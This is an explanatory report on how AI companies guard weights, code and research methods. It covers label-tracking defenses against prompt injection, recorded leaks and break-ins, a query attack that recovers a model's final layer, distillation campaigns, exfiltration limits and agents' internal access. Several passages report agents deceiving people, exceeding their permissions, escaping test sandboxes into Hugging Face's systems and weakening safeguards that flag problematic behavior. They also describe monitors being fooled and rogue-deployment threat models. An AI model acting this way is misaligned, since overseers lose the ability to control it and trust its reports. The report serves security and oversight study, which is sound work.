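Some defenses are meant to depend less on the model's judgment and motives. They attach labels to data, as the access rules for shared computers did, and a separate program blocks any action that would send data somewhere its label doesn't allow.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such defense, CaMeL, which uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The second reads documents and extracts the values the program needs, but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software outside both models, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before every action.

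Suppose Dr. Chen's manager, who may read the recipe, asks an agent to email Dr. Chen a summary of the week's notes. If the notes quote the recipe, the summary gets the recipe's label, and the interpreter blocks the email because Dr. Chen isn't on the list. Hidden instructions in the notes can't change the list, and a model acting to help a rival couldn't either, as long as the interpreter controls every channel for sending information out.

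The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that include hostile text. It completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The gap could be wider in research, because an agent often has to read a result before deciding what to do next, and CaMeL's planning model never sees the documents. The guarantees cover only the rules that someone has written, and an attacker might still learn something from indirect signs such as timing.

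*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system designed to reduce this loss. FIDES labels each item by who may read it and by whether its source is trustworthy. The planning model can move a labeled document without opening it, so it doesn't acquire the document's label. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model can answer questions about them in a narrow format such as yes or no, an arrangement that resembles Hanson's sealed box. On AgentDojo, FIDES safely completed tasks that simpler label tracking would have blocked, but tasks that require free use of the hidden text remain difficult.

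A company can also filter what a model writes instead of tracking its data. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the less costly of two such filters cut the share of inappropriate facts used by a single agent from 24.8 percent to about 6 percent. It also cut the share of necessary facts the agent gathered from 97 percent to 77.9 percent. Such a filter relies on another model's judgment, unlike an interpreter that checks labels, and will sometimes be wrong.

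### The missing comparison with people

These leak rates don't show whether an agent leaks more than the employee it replaces. The most direct comparison comes from ConfAIde, which showed each of its 270 stories to five crowd workers and asked them to choose between a reply that revealed the secret and one that didn't. A majority preferred the revealing reply in nine stories, or about 3 percent.

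The workers' much better result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 22 percent, because they chose between two finished replies, while GPT-4 had to write its own and had ten chances to slip. GPT-4's 6 percent error rate on the direct question is a fairer comparison. Choosing discretion in an online survey is also easier than keeping quiet in front of a frightened friend. The researchers collected no human answers for the meeting summaries.

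In the workplace tests, people mostly checked the materials. Sales professionals judged whether the records in *CRMArena-Pro* were realistic, but the refusal rates come only from models. Human annotators agreed with the *PiSAs* labels about who may know a fact in 80.6 percent of cases, so a conscientious employee who followed her own judgment would break the test's rules fairly often. Some of the models' apparent leaks may also be disagreements with the labels.

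There is no usable human figure to compare with the models' rate of deliberate leaks. The record of known American spies gives a yearly rate among people with clearances, while the staged company experiment gives the share of runs in which a model leaked in response to a temptation the researchers designed. Comparing them would require knowing how often working agents face such a temptation, or how many employees would send the blueprints if they received the same emails.

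## Recorded thefts and leaks of weights, code and methods

Most known thefts and leaks of AI companies' secrets happened through people, business software and publishing mistakes. Research agents haven't worked at these companies long enough to have much of a track record. But the known cases still show which secrets are easiest to take and how the owners found out, which matters to a company about to write its know-how into files for agents.

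### Weights

In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. A copy of Wikipedia's article at iiab.live dates the breach to October 6. It mentions only source code, but the files that spread online also included the weights of NovelAI's image model. Customers paid a subscription to use that model, but after the leak anyone with a good graphics card could run it for free, and hobbyists blended its weights into new models. An archive of takedown notices at GitHub (2022) includes one from NovelAI dated November 30, so the company was still dealing with the leak almost eight weeks later.

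Meta's Llama models leaked in 2023 without a break-in. Meta had given the weights to selected researchers, approved case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta learned of the leak when the public did. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that a user asked Meta to add it to the project's GitHub page. The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and programmers soon had them running on laptops.

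In the next well-known leak, in January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared online, and people guessed from its answers that it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a quantized copy, meaning its weights were less precise, and it carried a watermark that may have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch called it an old model, retrained from Meta's Llama 2. According to The Decoder, it still matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests.

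In July 2024, 4chan users shared what appeared to be Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model. Meta released the model to everyone the next day, so the company lost one day of secrecy to the leak.

No theft of a leading company's best closed weights is publicly known. The two Llama leaks come closest, but Meta had already shared the first model with outsiders and was about to publish the second. OpenAI and Anthropic both had security incidents in 2026, and each said it had found no sign that anyone took model weights.

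### Messages and meetings

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer information and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

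What the intruder did with the details is unknown. But people from many teams write in a staff forum and most of them can read all of it, so it is close to a shared record of what the staff know. The intruder could have learned from it why a method worked or which approach had failed, even though it contained no weights.

Someone can also record a conversation without touching the company's network. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Somebody had plugged it in about two days earlier. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research and product plans. Prosecutors accuse an engineer of installing it. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no permission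 to use the room.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how investigators linked an OpenAI employee to the device. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera inside, and it filmed him looking behind the television. He had also used a workplace productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

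The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A judge later granted him bail and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense argued in a motion, quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. The trial is due to begin in January.

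Nobody has shown publicly that the recorder captured anything valuable, and its contents were encrypted. But the case illustrates how little data a meeting contains. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text.

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Former members of DOGE, the US government's efficiency office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's retelling of a Washington Post story, gives the fullest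 account of Cathedral's draft report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that the exposed systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic denied that Cathedral had reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the weights. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes a spokesperson saying the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." Anthropic cut off the access that day and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

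Cathedral called the break-in a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organizations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic relies on its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

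By Anthropic's own account, outsiders got into systems used for everyday work, but the defenses around the weights held. That is only partly reassuring for research methods, because people discuss them in meetings and on Slack, and a company that lets agents learn from those conversations has a reason to keep records of more of them.

In an earlier break-in at OpenAI, on July 25, 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron combined two serious flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to the researchers, who are quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They used Anthropic's Claude in the attack. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached an internal code repository and then told OpenAI about the flaws. The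 repository was on GitHub, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026).

An employee's assistant account is an attractive target because it may hold months of conversations about work. It may also let an intruder into every other system the assistant can open.

### Code and drafts published by mistake

Anthropic exposed two sets of its own secrets within a week in March 2026, neither through theft. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an accidental data leak had revealed the existence of a new model, which Anthropic then confirmed it was testing with early customers. The model was Claude Mythos. The Decoder attributes the leak to human error in the company's content management system. Competitors learned that Anthropic had made a large advance,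 but the reports don't describe any release of the training method. Knowing about the advance could still help a rival, as with the wartime chain reaction.

A few days later, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users normally receive such a program as compressed code that is hard to read, but this package also contained a source map, which links the compressed code to the original and lets anyone reconstruct it. *Anthropic's Tumultuous Week* credits the security researcher Chaofan Shou with the discovery and gives the file's size as 59.8 megabytes. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) also lists the leak as a packaging error.

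A security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine said the leak exposed about 512,000 lines of Anthropic's code in 1,900 files. Readers found 44 switches for unreleased features and about 40 tools that require permission to use. Copies spread faster than Anthropic could remove them with takedown notices, and The Decoder counted more than 8,000 on GitHub.

Competitors could learn from Claude Code's leaked code how Anthropic had divided tasks among agents and controlled their permissions, and use those ideas without copying the code itself. Attackers could study it for weaknesses. The Decoder concluded that competitors now had a blueprint for copying the product's abilities. That probably overstates the loss, because those abilities come largely from the model, whose weights didn't leak. Google DeepMind also found that scaffolding often transferred badly to other systems.

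An agent with permission to publish could make the same mistake as a person, and many copies could make it before anyone noticed. A simple program can block the release of any package that contains a source map, whether a person or an agent prepared it.

### Abilities taken through the front door

Customers can learn something about a model's weights through the public interface alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

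The attack relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. Before the model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If the vocabulary has *v* tokens, the list of scores is

*z* = *W* × *h*,

where *h* is a list of *d* numbers that the model has computed from the prompt and *W* is a table of weights with *v* rows and *d* columns. *W* is the final layer, and *d*, the model's width, is one of the design choices that companies keep secret. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but *d* was only 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. So although each list of scores is very long, it can vary in only *d* independent directions.

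Carlini and colleagues sent more than *d* different prompts and stacked the resulting lists of scores into a table. They used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to count the independent directions in the table, and the count is *d*. The same calculation recovers *W*, except for an unknown *d* × *d* matrix that mixes its columns. The interface showed only the probabilities of the top few tokens, but it let customers raise any token's score, so the researchers could push each token into the visible group and calculate its original score.

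The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block or weaken it.

One layer is far from a working copy. For babbage it amounts to about 100 million numbers, and the deeper layers are harder to recover from the scores. A thief would mostly learn a detail of the model's design, whereas distillation copies a model's abilities.

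Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, accused three Chinese companies of running such campaigns against Claude. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

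Such campaigns are hard to spot partly because each account's use can look ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. Anthropic said it recognized the campaigns from patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and said MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

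OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a US House committee on China. It said people linked to DeepSeek had used disguised third-party routes to get around its restrictions and had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. The memo focused on these methods and did not include a count of exchanges comparable to Anthropic's.

The accused companies didn't respond to reporters' first requests for comment on Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material published with its paper in *Nature*. It said it hadn't deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That reply doesn't cover everything in the 2026 accusations.

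Outsiders can't check the counts, because only Anthropic has the account records. Anthropic also used the campaigns to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and those limits would hurt the companies it accused. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure what a model learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the total, but they could still matter if they were well chosen. Anthropic said some of them asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is especially useful for training.

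Compartments inside the company do nothing against this kind of copying. The distiller learns from the finished product, which reflects every team's work.

### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

The size of a model's weights protects them less when the connection is faster. A model with *n* parameters, stored at *b* bytes each, takes 8 × *n* × *b* / *r* seconds to send over a connection that carries *r* bits a second. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 8 trillion bits.

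| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| The same model at half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| A year of notes from 200 agents | 1.3 gigabytes | 1 second | 3 hours |
| The Claude Code source map | 59.8 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 8 minutes |
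| One agent's file of notes | 400 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 3 seconds |

The estimate for the year of notes is based on each agent writing ten 300-word notes a day. The 400-kilobyte file would hold about 67,000 words, the length of a short novel, and could easily contain a training recipe with the reasons behind it.

A limit of 1 megabit a second therefore lengthens the theft of the weights from 13 minutes to 93 days, but it barely delays the theft of the notes. To make copying the 400-kilobyte file of notes take as long, the company would have to limit the connection to 0.4 bits a second, or one character every 20 seconds, which is too slow for anyone to work over.

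*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's use of this defense, with early limits on how fast data can leave the secure computing environments where the company keeps its weights. A theft then either takes a long time or produces an unusual burst of traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. The announcement gave no figure for the limit, so the 1 megabit here is only an example.

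The right limit depends on how quickly the company notices a theft. If noticing takes a week, the limit has to be below about 13 megabits a second to prevent the thief from copying the whole trillion-parameter model in that time. The limit also has to apply to all connections combined, since ten connections at 1 megabit a second each would cut the 93 days to about nine. Compressing the weights would also shorten the theft, as the second row of the table shows, although storing them less precisely makes the stolen model somewhat worse.

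A company that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers, and a thief could hide stolen data in that traffic. If the servers send 100 megabits of answers a second, a thief who controlled them and could hide data in 1 percent of the traffic would again need 93 days, without causing an unusual burst that might reveal the theft. To detect the theft, the company would have to check whether the answers were what the model had produced.

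The same limits would slow an AI agent that tried to copy out its own model's weights. Tangermann reports that several leading developers admitted in 2026 that their models had escaped the "sandbox" environments meant to isolate them during tests and had got into other organizations' systems. Those incidents don't show that a model could copy out its own weights, because escaping a sandbox involves moving far less data than copying a trillion parameters.

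Limits on outgoing data would have stopped few of the recorded leaks. Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outsiders before those leaks happened, Anthropic published its source map itself, and the recorder at OpenAI was never meant to send its contents through the company's servers. Someone could also carry weights out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive, so the weights need guarded rooms and blocked ports as well. For research notes, a company has to control who can read them, because it can't rely on stopping them from leaving.

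### Thefts missing from the record

Most of these cases became public because someone wanted attention. Leakers posted the Llama and miqu weights for anyone to download. Cathedral and Hacktron wanted credit for their discoveries, and Anthropic wanted action against distillation. A foreign intelligence service that copied a company's weights would want to keep the theft secret, and the company might never find out.

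Even discovered thefts can stay private for a long time. The public learned of the OpenAI forum breach about 15 months after the company told its staff. The Google engineer convicted in January 2026 began uploading files in May 2022, and the US Department of Justice announced his arrest in March 2024. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

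No theft of the best weights is publicly known, but this is weaker evidence that none has happened than it seems. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that five thefts all stayed secret would be about one in three. The true chance of a theft becoming public is unknown, and it is probably lower for a skilled government than for a hobbyist who might post the weights online.

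The record is probably even less complete for methods. If someone runs stolen weights, the owner might recognize the model, as people recognized miqu from its answers. A stolen training method leaves no such trace in the finished model, and a rival could have discovered it independently. Researchers also take methods with them in memory when they change jobs, and no incident database records that as a leak.

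## What is known about agents' access inside AI companies

AI companies have published far more about how much work their agents do than about what the agents can read. Most public descriptions of how these companies compartmentalize information are about people's access, and some were written before the agents existed.

### Compartments for people

In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast how the company limited which employees knew its secrets. Anthropic had found design changes that made training more efficient, which Amodei called "compute multipliers" because each has the same effect as getting more computing power. The company told people about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. Anthropic had introduced these measures over the previous few months, and Amodei declined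 to give details that might help a thief.

Amodei said that if a company has 1,000 employees and everyone knows every secret, he could guarantee that it has both a leaker and a spy. The invented risk of 0.5 percent per employee per year in the earlier calculation gives a similar result, a 99.3 percent chance of at least one compromise a year among 1,000 people. He was less confident about protecting weights, and said that a government would succeed in stealing them if that were its top priority.

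In July 2025, the Financial Times described a similar practice at OpenAI, which staff called "information tenting." During work on the o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no internet connection, controlled entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocked outside connections unless somebody had approved them.

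Companies' published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, are much less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate," which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with strict compartments but a vague framework would score poorly.

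The frameworks also deal mainly with weights. Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from copying itself out. A company could probably meet that definition without limiting who reads its training recipes. Even for weights, the promises about insiders can be narrow. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025 covered insiders without access to systems that process weights, but excluded theft by sophisticated insiders.

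### How much research agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed published figures on agents' work. It compares the running time of coding agents with the working time of OpenAI's research staff. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for each day a researcher worked. Running time isn't the same as useful output, and many researchers ran several agents at once, some of which started more agents.

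OpenAI published newer figures in November, summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They cover tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the work they give to agents, so the figures don't show how much of the rise in agents' success comes from better models. Use of agents grew even faster than their success. The median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. In a survey question about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep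 the agents. A security team that tried to cut the agents' access sharply would therefore meet a lot of resistance.

These figures give little direct evidence about access, but the kinds of work they cover offer some clues. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems. This requires reading a run's logs, which usually record settings such as the learning rate. Some of OpenAI's agents therefore probably read at least parts of its training recipes routinely.

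Agents now also give researchers some of the help they used to get from other teams. According to OpenAI's September report, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined. This is good evidence that agents break down accidental silos, because an agent can only replace the person at the office hours if it can read much of what that person knew. Relying on agents may also remove a small safeguard, since a colleague who gets a strange question about another team's systems can ask why the person wants to know.

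At least one piece of software has had broad access to researchers' work with agents. OpenAI used what it calls an "agentic classifier" on researchers' sessions with their agents to estimate success rates, and also sorted the agents' output across the research organization by type of work. The report doesn't mention whether OpenAI excluded sessions from restricted projects. If those sessions were included, the classifier had access to material from several restricted projects at once, even if no researcher could query the classifier.

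Agents at OpenAI have been able to change sensitive systems as well. In October, the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. A compartment that depends on such safeguards needs to keep agents from editing them.

Anthropic's best-known examples reveal less about access to company secrets. In one, a team of about 950 agents searched DNA data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes another, in which agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. They reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The models they improved were small and open, so the agents could have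 done the work without seeing how Anthropic trains its own. Both projects show that a lot of research can happen outside the most sensitive compartments, but they don't show how much the agents working on Anthropic's next model can read, or where those agents leave their findings for each other.

### What outside reviewers saw

The broadest outside look at internal agents is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning text, and answered questions about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress.

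METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which roughly cover what agents could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

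According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do in order to finish the task or seem to. For example, some got around safeguards or used resources they were not meant to have. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Ordinary overreach may matter more for compartments than rogue deployment does. An agent that is stuck on a data problem and can reach the training recipe has a reason to use it, even if the agent doesn't want to harm the company. Telling an agent to stay out of a folder is therefore much weaker protection than giving it an account that can't open the folder.

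The companies' monitors varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behavior. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought the models it studied would find it very hard to disable monitors, because those models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

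This makes monitoring look promising, but a monitor that covers every project needs access to every compartment, and so does anyone who can investigate its alerts without restrictions.

METR disclosed that any of the companies could have left the process silently before approving the use of its information, and that all of them could redact or anonymize what they had shared. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. The report's general conclusions are probably reliable, but its executive summary doesn't list which files the agents at each company could open.

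In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for each other, plus 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning (Sabin, 2026, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). If they had split the messages and files evenly and worked eight hours a day, each person would have had about seven seconds per item.

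The investigators who reviewed the incident relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in it. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but there is no way to confirm this. The review shows why it is hard to divide an investigation into compartments. If people kept to their own part of the evidence, none of them would see the whole, and an agent that read everything for them would have all of it in one context.

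The messages also show that agents can build their own shared store. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, such a store would carry the labels of everything in it, but a company can only label a store it knows about. These messages concerned a test, and Sabin doesn't report that they contained research secrets.

In November 2026, OpenAI began a more regular form of outside review. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An assessor who moves between rival companies is much like Brewer and Nash's analyst, who may not read a second oil company's files after reading the first's. A cooling-off period is weaker than that ban because it only gives the first company's secrets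 time to go out of date.

### Whose permissions an agent has

The most important fact for compartments is whether an agent can read only what its user is allowed to read. If it can read more and shares it freely, a tent like OpenAI's restricts only what people tell each other.

An agent's access may depend on whether it runs under a researcher's account or its own. When a researcher starts a coding agent from her own machine, it normally runs under her account and can access the same files she can. A persistent agent keeps working after she leaves and may serve several people, so it often needs its own account. OpenAI has described running persistent agents with "agent identity," along with sandboxes, automatic review and tools for observing what they do. A separate identity lets a company distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and restrict them separately. But an agent with its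 own identity could have fewer permissions than the researcher or many more, so knowing that it has one doesn't tell us how much it can access.

| Question | What is documented | What those accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies divide research methods among staff? | Anthropic did in 2023, and the Financial Times reported it of OpenAI in 2025 | How many people can now reach each secret |
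| Do agents do a large share of research work? | OpenAI's agents ran 3.1 days for each human workday in August 2026 | How much of that work involved restricted methods |
| Does software read many researchers' sessions? | OpenAI's classifier did | Whether it skipped restricted projects |
| Do companies monitor their agents? | METR found working monitors of varying quality | Whether monitors respect compartments |
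| Does an agent's read access follow its user's compartments? | OpenAI uses separate identities for persistent agents | Whose permissions apply, and what happens when one agent serves two teams |

METR's summary and OpenAI's September report also leave open whether companies train new models on their research agents' transcripts. Such training could put secrets into the new models' weights regardless of the agents' permissions.

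A company could test in an afternoon whether its agents reveal restricted information to people who lack permission to see it. It would put a file with an invented code name in one compartment, then ask someone without access to that compartment to try to get the name from every agent she can use. If any agent gives her the name, the compartment isn't secure. The company would need to repeat the test each time someone connects an agent to a new data store, and a failure to get the name wouldn't rule out leaks through vaguer answers. Still, a result such as "no one outside the compartment obtained the code name from any of our 40 agents" would be much more informative than a promise of appropriate controls.

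Rules about who may use a model are separate from rules about what the model may read. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules of the first kind. It recommends that companies grant access to their most advanced internal systems in tiers, based on necessity and possibly on security clearance. It also acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies use such systems. Tiers would help keep a dangerous model away from most staff, but if 150 people can use a model that can read every repository, all 150 could still get at every secret in them.

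### Secrets that models produce

Agents can discover secrets as well as read ones that people already know. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December 2026, said that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

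A company can put the written results in a compartment like any other document. Deleting an agent's context can remove a recipe that the agent has only read. But if the agent discovered the result itself, the same weights may produce it again after the context is deleted.

This suggests that need-to-know rules have to cover the ability to find the result as well as the result itself. Someone who isn't allowed to read the cryptographic work, but can use the same model with enough computing power and a good question, might have the model redo the work without breaking any rule on file access.

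If each independent attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the result, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If a hint, such as the name of the weak algorithm, raises the chance to one in 100, reaching the same 63 percent takes only 100 attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show why the companies had good reason to withhold the names of the algorithms as well as the methods. Announcing the result without either might still encourage others to look for it.

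Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too, although the two may have found different weaknesses. Secrecy of this kind mostly delays rediscovery. That delay can be enough for cryptography, because people can use it to switch to safer algorithms. But a company with a secret training method would want to stay ahead for as long as possible, and it has no similar switch that would end its need for secrecy.

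Training methods have some protection that mathematical results lack. A model can sometimes find a proof by reasoning alone, but an agent must run experiments to find out whether a new training method works. A company that controls who may start large training runs therefore limits who can confirm a rediscovered method, unless the method works at small scale.

The alternative is to restrict the model. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it required researchers to run its Astra model in higher-security environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, according to the September report, the computing power that reinforcement learning experiments used on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Their use of other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

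Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question and the total fell by only about 2 percent. By this measure, the restriction disrupted research little. But computing power is only an input to research, and the researchers may have been running less valuable experiments on weaker models. The data also cover only a week, and the restriction was a response to hacking abilities, not to fears that staff would rediscover a secret.

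Restricting access to a model works less well once it is for sale. Customers can then use the same weights, even if they can't download them, and the company has to rely on refusals and on filters that detect dangerous requests. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a company's own employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's safety filters. A company can't rely on the model's refusals to keep information compartmentalized in these versions.

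### What companies have to report

Public rules have begun to cover models that companies use internally. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. They compare California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The two state laws have nearly identical wording on internal use. Companies that sign the EU code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

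| Subject | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | Describe all the security measures in place |
| Insiders | Covered by the rule on weights | Protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage |
| Internal use | Describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from it, including a model that gets around oversight | Describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
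| Regular reports | On internal-use risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | To the European AI Office |
| Urgent reports | In California, within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident, depending on severity |

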